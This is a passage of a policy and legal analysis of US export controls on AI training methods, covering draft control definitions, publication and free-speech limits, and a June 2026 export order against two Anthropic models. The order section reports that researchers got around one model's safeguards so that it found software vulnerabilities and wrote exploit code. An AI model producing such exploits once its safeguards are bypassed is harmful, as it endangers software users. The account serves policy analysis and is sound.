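The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. On 12 May 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only explaining how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO also noted that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect, so for a year companies had faced a licence requirement that officials had instructions not to enforce.

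On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The change removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed weights, but kept a few of the rule's provisions on chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Most closed weights are now probably EAR99, like most unpublished methods. The weights entry was on the control list for 22 months without anyone enforcing it, so it provides almost no evidence of how a compute threshold would work in practice.

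BIS may issue a new rule under section 1758. On 4 June 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a BIS rule called "Critical Technologies Controls". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) quotes the official description, which refers only to "changes based on Section 1758 technology controls". It is unclear whether the rule covers any AI methods or has come out of review.

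BIS avoided the problem of definition in its June 2026 order to Anthropic. According to *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026), the order relied partly on the emerging-technology power but simply named two models.

### Four ways to write a control on methods

A rule about the compute-saving method has to start from how the method works. Suppose a small model scores each piece of training text, and the large model skips the pieces it would learn little from. Suppose the company also used 5 × 10²⁴ operations on experiments to develop this method. BIS could try to control its export to China with any of the following hypothetical definitions.

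| Basis of the definition | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Named technique | Unpublished technology for training a language model in which a smaller model scores training text and the training program skips low-scoring text |
| Measured efficiency gain | Unpublished technology that reduces the operations needed to train a model of a given quality by 25 percent or more |
| Scale of the experiments | Unpublished results of AI training experiments that together used 10²⁴ operations or more |
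| End use | Unpublished AI training technology, if the exporter knows that a company headquartered in China will use it in a training run of 10²⁶ operations or more |

All four cover the method, although the end-use wording does so only when the exporter knows about such a training run.

The company's engineers could easily apply the definition that names the technique, but it also covers routine data cleaning, because developers use small models to filter spam out of training text. BIS could narrow the definition, as it did for the geospatial tool, by covering only methods in which the scores change while the large model is learning. A laboratory that calculated all its scores in advance would then be outside the rule and might keep most of the saving. The definition would also miss every other way of saving a third of the computation.

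A more serious problem is that the control list is public. An entry detailed enough to exclude spam filters would reveal to every rival that changing the scores during training works. Physicists kept their graphite measurement secret in 1940 to avoid giving this kind of help. BIS could instead put the details in a letter to the company, but the letter would not bind another laboratory that found the same method.

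A rule that names a technique can go out of date within weeks, as soon as someone finds a variant or publishes the original. China's catalogue of restricted technologies also names techniques, so it has the same problem. The vocabulary also changes. Under a recent executive order, the November 2026 rule replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

A rule could control any technique that cuts the computation needed to train a model by a set percentage. This would cover different methods with the same effect without revealing how any of them worked. However, the saving has to be measured against a baseline. A student who removed duplicate pages from a badly prepared dataset might cut the computation by a quarter, and the rule would treat this as a controlled discovery. The rule would also miss a method that gave a model an entirely new ability, because there would be no earlier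 training run to compare it with.

Companies would also struggle to decide which part of the work was controlled. Suppose the saving came from five changes that each reduced the computation by 8 percent. Any three would save 22 percent and any four 28 percent, so whichever change came fourth would cross the line. BIS controls only technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a threshold, and no single change here is peculiarly responsible. An engineer could explain the five changes in separate conversations, each of which would stay below the limit.

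The baseline would also move quickly. If the efficiency of ordinary methods tripled each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 for AI training, they would need 25 percent less compute than the original baseline after about three months. A rule with a fixed baseline would then cover ordinary practice, at least where it was unpublished. If BIS kept updating the baseline, and other developers found their own routes to the same saving, the saving from the company's method would fall below 25 percent in about six weeks. BIS would need to repeat its measurements constantly, and a reliable test might require two expensive training runs.

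BIS could define controlled techniques by the scale of the experiments that produced them. It would be assuming that the most valuable knowledge comes from work that few organisations can afford. A company could check its computing records to see whether the rule applied, and most university groups would be exempt at first. The definition would also cover knowledge from failed experiments, a valuable part of training know-how that the other definitions handle badly.

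But it would also cover trivial results. If a large set of experiments showed that a new setting made no difference, the company would need a licence to mention this to a Chinese employee. In a leading laboratory, most discussions of recent work might be covered. Yet a researcher who first tried the scoring idea on tiny models, using 10²¹ operations, could explain it to a Chinese laboratory without a licence. The Chinese laboratory could then run the large experiments itself.

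It is also unclear which experiments would count. Unlike a model's final training run, which has its own budget, a research programme may draw on years of tests by several teams. The threshold would also gradually reach smaller organisations as computing gets cheaper and experiments get larger. If experimental computing grew fourfold a year, a group now using a sixteenth of the limit would reach it in two years.

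If a rule defined controlled knowledge by its end use, BIS would not have to describe any technique, so it would not give one away or need to keep up with new ones. A current model is the November 2026 rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries such as China. BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of processing performance, which equals 2,500 chips rated at 4,800, one of the levels at which its main chip control begins.

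That rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat. This kind of exemption makes more sense for chips than for knowledge. Morrison Foerster points out that the chip rule also applies to later changes in use, so a data centre would need a licence if it switched from an exempt purpose to a restricted one. An engineer who learned the compute-saving method for a shopping website could use it on a language model a month later. No one would export anything at that point, and no one could realistically take the knowledge back.

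The end-use draft would wrongly cover minor help, such as an unpublished fix for a program that loads data too slowly, if the customer was planning a large enough training run. It would miss a sale to a customer whose plans the exporter did not know, or whose next run was just below 10²⁶ operations. The method being sold makes it easier to stay below that threshold, because it reduces the number of operations a run needs. This definition would probably still go out of date more slowly than the others, because BIS would mainly have to update one number.

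The end-use wording is the best starting point for someone who wants to stop American firms from selling expertise to Chinese laboratories. BIS could replace the threshold with a list of named developers, much as Dagher proposes for training data. A vendor would then know that it needed a licence without deciding how original its method was. Such a control would not help people who want to keep dangerous methods from everyone, because it would depend on who receives them.

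Licensing officers would then have to make the difficult judgement of which methods are important and which are routine help, one application at a time. Each company would have to explain its secret to them to get a decision.

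## How publication and free speech limit controls

All four hypothetical definitions of a controlled training method began with the word "unpublished". BIS would need that word because the EAR exclude information that is already public and research that scientists are free to publish. BIS could try to remove these exclusions, but Americans would then need a licence to publish their own ideas. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, makes such a requirement difficult to impose.

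### What counts as published

The published-information exclusion in *§ 734.7 Published*, from the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), covers unclassified technology and software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Information qualifies if it is available in an open library, on a public website, in a talk at an open conference or through a subscription that anyone can buy.

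The exclusion applies even if the author had no licence to publish. If BIS restricted exports of the compute-saving method to China, the company would need a licence to explain it to one Chinese laboratory. As the rule is written, the company could still post the method online without a licence, where every Chinese laboratory could read it, and the information would then fall outside the EAR. But few companies would give away a valuable secret to escape a licence requirement.

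The exclusion also covers some information that is not yet public. Authors may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal editors, peer reviewers or the organisers of an open conference, provided they intend it to become public if accepted. The co-authors, editors and reviewers may be foreign.

### What "intended to be published" means

The fundamental-research exclusion protects most university research even before publication. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and for which the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Technology from such research is outside the EAR if it is "intended to be published".

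The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treats research results as intended for publication to the extent that the researchers are free to publish them without restriction. BIS adds in its guidance that it does not matter whether a journal accepts the work. The exclusion therefore probably covers much of the training know-how in a university laboratory, including failed experiments that nobody writes up.

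A sponsor may review a paper before publication only to check that it does not endanger patent rights, if this causes no more than a temporary delay, or that it does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. Suppose the company pays a university group to test its compute-saving method. The group's results remain excluded if the contract lets the company remove its own secrets from the draft, but not if it lets the company block results it dislikes. The company's method stays under the EAR in both cases, because the exclusion does not cover controlled technology given to researchers for use in a project.

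If a government contract lets an agency withhold permission to publish, or limits the participation of foreigners, the results are also outside the fundamental research exclusion until the researchers have met those conditions and are free to publish. A general reminder that export laws exist does not count as such a condition. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its staff that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship limits on who may join a research team. A university that agreed to keep Chinese students off a project as a precaution could therefore bring the project under the export rules it was trying to avoid.

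Researchers can regain the protection once the restrictions expire. If researchers voluntarily submit work for government review and release it in line with that review, BIS also treats it as intended for publication. So the AI companies that paused their cryptography research at the NSA's request could still publish it later without an export licence, if the agency agreed.

### One method from notebook to preprint

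Suppose BIS has listed the compute-saving method for China, and a university group and a company discover it independently. The university group is free to publish. The company keeps the method secret at first and later decides to publish a paper that leaves out its training settings.

| Stage | University group | Company |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher shows a lab notebook to a Chinese colleague in the US who has no green card | No licence needed, because this is fundamental research | Licence needed for a deemed export |
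| A researcher explains the method at a closed seminar attended by Chinese visitors | No licence needed; the seminar is not publication, but the research exclusion still applies | Licence needed |
| The authors submit a paper to an open conference | No licence needed, even if a reviewer is in China | No licence needed for the paper; the settings remain controlled |
| The authors post a preprint on arXiv, a public website for research papers | Outside the EAR | The preprint is outside the EAR; the settings remain controlled |

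The university group could lose the research exclusion at any stage before it posts the preprint. This would happen if the group agreed to keep the results confidential in return for an invitation to the seminar, or if two members decided to found a start-up and keep the method to themselves. BIS says that technology becomes subject to the EAR once researchers, an institution or a company decide to keep it restricted or proprietary.

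The research exclusion also covers corporate research groups that are free to publish, because its definition does not mention universities. But the leading AI companies keep their best methods secret, so the exclusion does not cover those methods until the companies decide to publish them. A university group that is free to publish can discuss the same method with a Chinese student from the first day.

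A control on unpublished techniques would mainly affect a few companies, and would last only until someone else published the same technique. If a university group found a method six months after a company did, the group's paper would end the control for everyone.

### Could BIS narrow the exclusions?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote the exclusions for published information and fundamental research, and it can rewrite them. It replaced the definitions of both terms in 2016, in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*. BIS says in its rules on scope that those rules show how far the government has used its legal authority over exports, not how far that authority extends.

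The EAR already makes two exceptions to its exclusion of published material. Some encryption software stays subject to the EAR even after publication. This was the only exception in the 2018 Code of Federal Regulations, but BIS added one for firearms in January 2020. If someone posts a file that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make certain gun parts, the file remains subject to the EAR.

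BIS could write a similar exception for AI. It might control posted training code that is ready to run on a large cluster of chips, but not papers. This would be easier to defend than a control on ideas, but it would do little to contain the compute-saving method, because an engineer could write the code after reading the paper.

Congress barred Commerce from using Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control technology covered by the exemption for "informational materials", such as publications, in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. BIS might instead rely on its more general powers under the 2018 act. Cremean argues that courts usually uphold export agencies' decisions. However, some judges have been much less deferential when a licensing rule applied to scientific writing.

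### The hydrogen bomb article

American courts presume that a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it occurs, is unconstitutional. The best-known test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, when the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only one other justice joined his opinion, but later courts have often used its wording.

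In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge in the Western District of Wisconsin found that the government had met this test. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government learned of the article when the magazine sent the Energy Department a copy to check for accuracy. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

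Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he found that it contained important concepts that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a bomb sooner. Only five countries had a hydrogen bomb at the time, although the United States had first tested one about 26 years earlier.

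The judge then compared the two possible mistakes. A wrongful ban would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected by a later court, while wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war, which nobody could reverse. He also thought the public could debate nuclear policy without the technical details. He said the Pentagon Papers were different because they were a history of past events. He noted that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing nuclear data, though he said he would have granted the injunction even without it.

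In June 1979 the magazine asked the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin to lift the ban, arguing that the secret was already out. The government had mistakenly declassified two reports containing the key concepts, and visitors could have read them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Newspapers and magazines had also printed fragments. The court kept the ban, holding that the government's error had not put the reports in the public domain and that the press articles were too speculative.

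The ban ended when the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the information, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the entry *United States v. The Progressive* in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. No higher court ruled on the injunction, so the case is a weak precedent.

In United States v. Progressive (1979), a federal court temporarily blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, partly because it could help a country avoid blind alleys in developing one. The same reasoning would help a government that wanted to restrict AI research, since a short paper can save a rival laboratory from failed experiments. Preventing publication would be harder than in 1979, though, because researchers can post a preprint in minutes and most would not send it to the government first.

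### Encryption code as speech

In the 1990s the United States required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. This is the closest US precedent for controlling the publication of AI techniques, because the dispute was over algorithms.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he could publish a paper about it, its source code and instructions in English. The department said he needed a licence for all three, and exempted the paper only after he sued. Responsibility for these licences passed to the Commerce Department in 1996, so the case became a challenge to the EAR.

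In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code was different because it could control a computer, but the majority replied that a practical function does not cancel the protection speech would otherwise have.

The panel objected in particular to the licensing system. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, which the panel considered almost no limit. The regulations set a 90-day deadline for a decision, but no deadline applied once officials referred an application to the president. A rejected applicant could not challenge the refusal in court. The panel concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint.

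This ruling was narrower than its reputation. The panel did not hold that all software is speech, and the government had not argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security. The dissenting judge thought exporting encryption code was more like supplying a tool than speaking, and would have limited Bernstein's challenge to his own academic use.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened the rules, and the court sent the case back to the trial court in 2000. Bernstein lost in 2003 because the trial judge held that he no longer had standing to sue.

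Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but might need one for the same chapter in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Unlike the *Bernstein* panel, it did not strike down the licensing rules. It said that courts should consider the code's function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the rule would reduce them directly. The judges sent the case back for a decision under the new, looser rules.

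The government had more success against Philip Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a floppy disk containing source code from a cryptography textbook. The State Department had allowed exports of the book but not the disk. In 1996 a district court in Washington upheld the restriction without deciding whether code was protected speech. An appeals court sent the case back the following year because the Commerce Department had taken over the licensing.

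Both appeals courts that discussed source code in the three encryption cases thought it could be protected speech. Only *Junger* remains as a precedent, and the court in that case did not decide whether national security could justify the licences. None of the three cases produced a lasting decision on a law requiring scientists to get permission before publishing an idea in plain English.

A new licensing rule for AI papers would share some of the faults that the *Bernstein* panel found. The 2018 act still exempts BIS's actions under it from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies. BIS's letters to individual companies, such as the June 2026 order to Anthropic, also leave officials broad discretion. BIS could strengthen its legal position by publishing clear criteria, setting a short deadline for every decision and giving applicants a quick route to court.

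### Could AI research meet the prior-restraint test?

Mark and Scher divide controls into two kinds of prior restraint. A licensing system that lets officials approve or refuse a release is an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts may accept if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. An outright ban on publishing a class of research is a "classic" prior restraint, and they put classification of AI research in this group. A secret label does not itself stop anyone from publishing, so the government would have to enforce it, usually by seeking a court injunction, and would then have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

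Mark and Scher think it would be difficult to justify restraining the publication of AI algorithmic knowledge. The government had seen hydrogen bombs explode before it sued *The Progressive*, but they wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. They conclude that a classification law would need to include provisions that justify such a restraint.

The compute-saving method would probably fail the test:

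- The harm is indirect. Publication would help a rival train a model more cheaply, and the damage would depend on what that model could do and how the rival used it.
- It is not immediate. Even a laboratory that understood the method at once would need 60 days to train a model that had previously taken 90.
- It may not be irreparable. The United States would lose part of a lead, but American companies could keep using the method and discover others.

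The government could answer that Judge Warren also accepted a long chain of events, since a country that read Morland's article would still have needed years to build a bomb. But that chain ended in a weapon that could kill millions of people, and the government would need strong evidence linking an AI method with many ordinary uses to a similar danger. It would also have to show that its rivals did not already know the method. For decades, only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, while OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek in reasoning models lasted about four months.

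The government would have a stronger case for blocking publication of a method for removing the safeguards from a widely available model, if government tests showed that the altered model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could use the method immediately, and nobody could undo a large epidemic. A court would still want to know how much the model added to information already available, and how likely an amateur was to succeed.

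The government's strongest case for blocking publication may be a working attack on widely used encryption, such as one that exploits the weaknesses AI companies reported in 2026. Criminals could use the attack the day it was published, and once someone had copied and decoded a message, its privacy would be lost for good. The government could also ask for a ban only until companies fixed their systems, which a judge would accept more readily than permanent secrecy.

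Congress could punish publication afterwards instead of blocking it in advance. Courts would probably apply strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. Mark and Scher think that national security can sometimes satisfy this test, and that the government need not always prove imminent harm. But punishing the publisher would not recover a method that thousands of people had already downloaded.

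Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not model weights. People write, read and discuss algorithms, whereas weights serve only as instructions to a machine. They say the *Bernstein* panel denied protection to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, but the panel expressed no opinion on object code, so the status of weights is more open than they suggest. If they are right, the government has more freedom to control weights than algorithms, which is another reason for it to prefer controls on finished models.

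### Telling a foreign employer in private

An engineer who privately explains a compute-saving method to a Chinese company has a weaker free speech claim than one who publishes it. The private explanation is part of a job or a sale, the public learns nothing from it, and the engineer may be breaking a promise to a former employer.

Two cases that Mark and Scher discuss favour the government. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert help to foreign terrorist groups, even though the help was training in peaceful conflict resolution. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. In 2008 a district court allowed an engineer to be prosecuted for exporting software that simulated nuclear reactions, despite his argument that code is speech.

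Neither case settles how courts would treat AI engineers. A judge might ask for better evidence of danger when the help goes to a commercial laboratory in Shanghai rather than a terrorist group. The *Bernstein* panel pointed out that Americans have a right to speak to foreign audiences, and that the export rules restrict conversations inside the United States. Courts would probably be most willing to uphold a licence requirement for paid engineering help to a named Chinese developer. A rule that stopped two colleagues in San Francisco from discussing their work would be harder to justify, and a ban on publication would be the hardest.

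The easiest rule to defend in court would help preserve an American lead, but preventing misuse would also require stopping publication.

The government can also ask people to give up some of their freedom to publish. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's agreement to submit his writing for review. Researchers who accepted similar terms in return for a clearance or a place on a secret project would find it hard to object later. Secrecy agreements could therefore protect the methods of a government-led AI project with much less constitutional risk than a law that bound researchers who had never agreed to secrecy.

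### The Dutch licence for bird flu research

Other countries may have more power than the United States to control scientific papers. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The group submitted a paper on the work to the American journal *Science*. A US advisory board, whose recommendations were not legally binding, first recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work, then supported publication of a revised version in March 2012.

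The Dutch government went further and told Fouchier that sending the paper abroad was an export of technology that required a licence under the European Union's rules on dual-use items. Fouchier applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April 2012, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Erasmus challenged the requirement in court. The EU rules exempted information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", but a Dutch district court held in 2013 that neither exemption applied. It found that the paper contained new methods that were not yet public, and that the research had a practical aim. An appeals court set this judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding what the exemptions cover.

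The EU kept both exemptions when it replaced the regulation in 2021, but they are narrower than the American ones. The public-domain exemption covers information that is already available and does not mention manuscripts submitted to a journal. The definition of basic research excludes work aimed mainly at a specific practical goal, as most research on making AI training cheaper is. If the EU added the compute-saving method to its control list, a Dutch university might need a licence to submit a paper on it to an American conference, while an American university could submit the same paper to a Dutch conference without one.

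## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government applied the deemed-export rule to Anthropic's newest models. For two weeks, the company needed a licence to give even its own foreign employees access to them. The order covered finished models, not the methods used to train them, but no earlier case had come as close to testing the rule inside a leading AI laboratory.

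### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos, which has fewer, only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either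 model to any country or to any foreign person "wherever located". The letter expressly covered deemed exports and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain the danger.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. A customer in Ohio might be a citizen, a green card holder or a student on a visa, and only the student would count as a foreign person. So the company switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not restrict. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

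Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the order denied foreigners a capability they could already get elsewhere. But these were the company's own tests, and they covered only the reported technique. Officials may also have feared that someone would find a broader bypass, since the model behind Fable's safeguards also powered Mythos.

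The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos for a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the letter cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases. The controls on Fable ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

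By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable future models, staff to help with testing, and significant computing power.

### Two legal grounds

Mayer Brown sets out the two powers the letter relied on. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, lets Commerce control emerging technologies on an interim basis. It is part of the provision also known as section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

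Lawyers called the order novel partly because it appeared to treat a model as "technology". The 2025 Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, not the model as a whole. The EAR define technology by the item it relates to, but the letter did not identify an item. Their definition includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, so it was not written with products like Fable in mind.

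The order also treated remote use as a release. Fable runs on a remote server, so customers receive its answers but not its weights or source code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on those opinions, which were still on the agency's website when BIS sent the letter.

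A bill in Congress suggests that many legislators also thought BIS lacked this power. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by a large majority in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill is only modest evidence of what existing law means, because Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

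Mayer Brown also questions the order's reach. It accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the military-intelligence rule applies to particular countries, while the order required permission for every foreign person, including Canadians.

### The government's defence and the lawsuit

On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether Commerce followed the interagency and public-notice process for identifying an emerging technology. The members also asked whether officials had tested other models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

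Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member asked about press accounts that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm them, but denied that a phone call was the basis for the order and said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the models. He added that such assessments are the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

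Kessler also said that no interagency review had taken place and none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but BIS does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. This argument is stronger for the military-intelligence ground than for the emerging-technology ground, because under section 1758 several agencies identify a technology together before Commerce controls it.

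Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This makes it harder to tell what standard Fable had failed to meet. It does not prove the order was a mistake, since officials could reasonably want even better safeguards around a sufficiently dangerous model.

A court might have settled some of these questions. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Legion had built its platform on Fable and had employees in Canada. It argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

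Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The dismissal left open whether a model is technology and whether remote access is an export. Later challenges could end the same way, because BIS can withdraw a letter long before a judge rules on it.

### If the letter had named a training method

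If Lutnick's letter had restricted the compute-saving method instead of two models, BIS would have avoided both novel legal steps. An unpublished training method is much closer to the ordinary meaning of technology, and explaining it to a foreign colleague is a standard example of a release. Lawyers could still have objected to the worldwide scope and the lack of interagency review.

Anthropic could also have worked out much more easily whom the order covered. An employer can check the citizenship and immigration status of the few people who know a method, but Anthropic could not do this for its customers. It could have closed the relevant files to foreign staff that evening and kept selling the models, because using a model does not normally teach a customer how the company trained it.

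The burden would instead have fallen on the research team, whose members would have needed a licence to discuss the next experiment with their foreign colleagues.

The June order provides little evidence of how serious that disruption would be. It applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, but the company's two public statements describe the loss to customers and do not say which projects its foreign researchers had to stop. The government exempted those employees from the Mythos restriction on 26 June, four days before it let the public use Fable again. Officials may have concluded that keeping them out did little for security, or that Anthropic needed them to fix the safeguards quickly.

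The order also shows why access to a model is easier to control than knowledge. Anthropic could cut off every customer within hours because none of them had a copy of the weights. If a researcher had already explained the compute-saving method to a Chinese laboratory, a letter to Anthropic would not have stopped the laboratory from using it.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality. With such controls, a company might be able to keep serving Americans under a future order on models instead of shutting down completely, though it would have to collect identity documents from a very large number of people.

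### Government review before release

Ten days before the export order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the two sides can choose trusted partners to receive it early. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the reviews focus on cyber capabilities and other national security concerns, and that the executive order expressly does not create mandatory licensing.

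OpenAI also came under pressure from the administration before the system was ready, so on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted this as the best route to a wider release but did not want it to become the long-term default.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Kessler's testimony supports this view. Asked what would happen if the next company did not come forward, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had tools to limit the spread of their models. But cooperating does not rule out an order, since Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards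 in the weeks before its release.

Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell exactly what it requires. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but developers can use a public threshold, based on computing power or capability, to tell whether the government will review their model. This would give developers more warning than Anthropic had in June.

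The framework also has limited reach abroad. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the US government, and Chinese developers have little reason to care about that. It also does not restrict open models after release. Officials have said the system reviews finished models before release, so a laboratory could pass without discussing who had learned its training methods.

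### The November rule on remote computing

In November 2026, BIS addressed a different kind of remote access in the rule that also removed the control-list entry for model weights. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced American chips may be able to rent time on them in another country to train its own models. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency says it wants to stop companies from using such rentals to get around the limits on chip sales.

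For new shipments, the licence requirement applies to chips bound for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale, not to renting out the computers. Shipping a chip is clearly an export, so BIS did not have to decide whether renting a computer is one too. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator may not be able to stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites.

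The rule also covers data centres already serving these customers. They have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Their chips have already arrived, so BIS is using the prospect of withholding later shipments to influence the service they provide. BIS would have much less leverage over a foreign laboratory that had learned the compute-saving method, since the laboratory could keep using it without further shipments.

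## Can controls on the transfer of know-how be enforced?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mostly enforces its rules by tracking goods. Its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* lists 232 seizures and 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, nearly all of them after an item had shipped. Officials can visit a data centre and count the servers, but they have nothing to count when a foreign laboratory learns a compute-saving method, so investigators need evidence of the transfer itself.

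### How a method leaves a laboratory

Copied files usually leave the most evidence. If an engineer emails a memo describing a method to a friend in Shanghai, the company's systems can record the sender, the time and the attachment. BIS does not monitor private networks, so only the company is likely to notice quickly, and it may not. In the Ding case, Google missed uploads for a year. Once someone finds the email, the legal question is simple, because sending the memo without a licence was a violation if BIS had listed the method.

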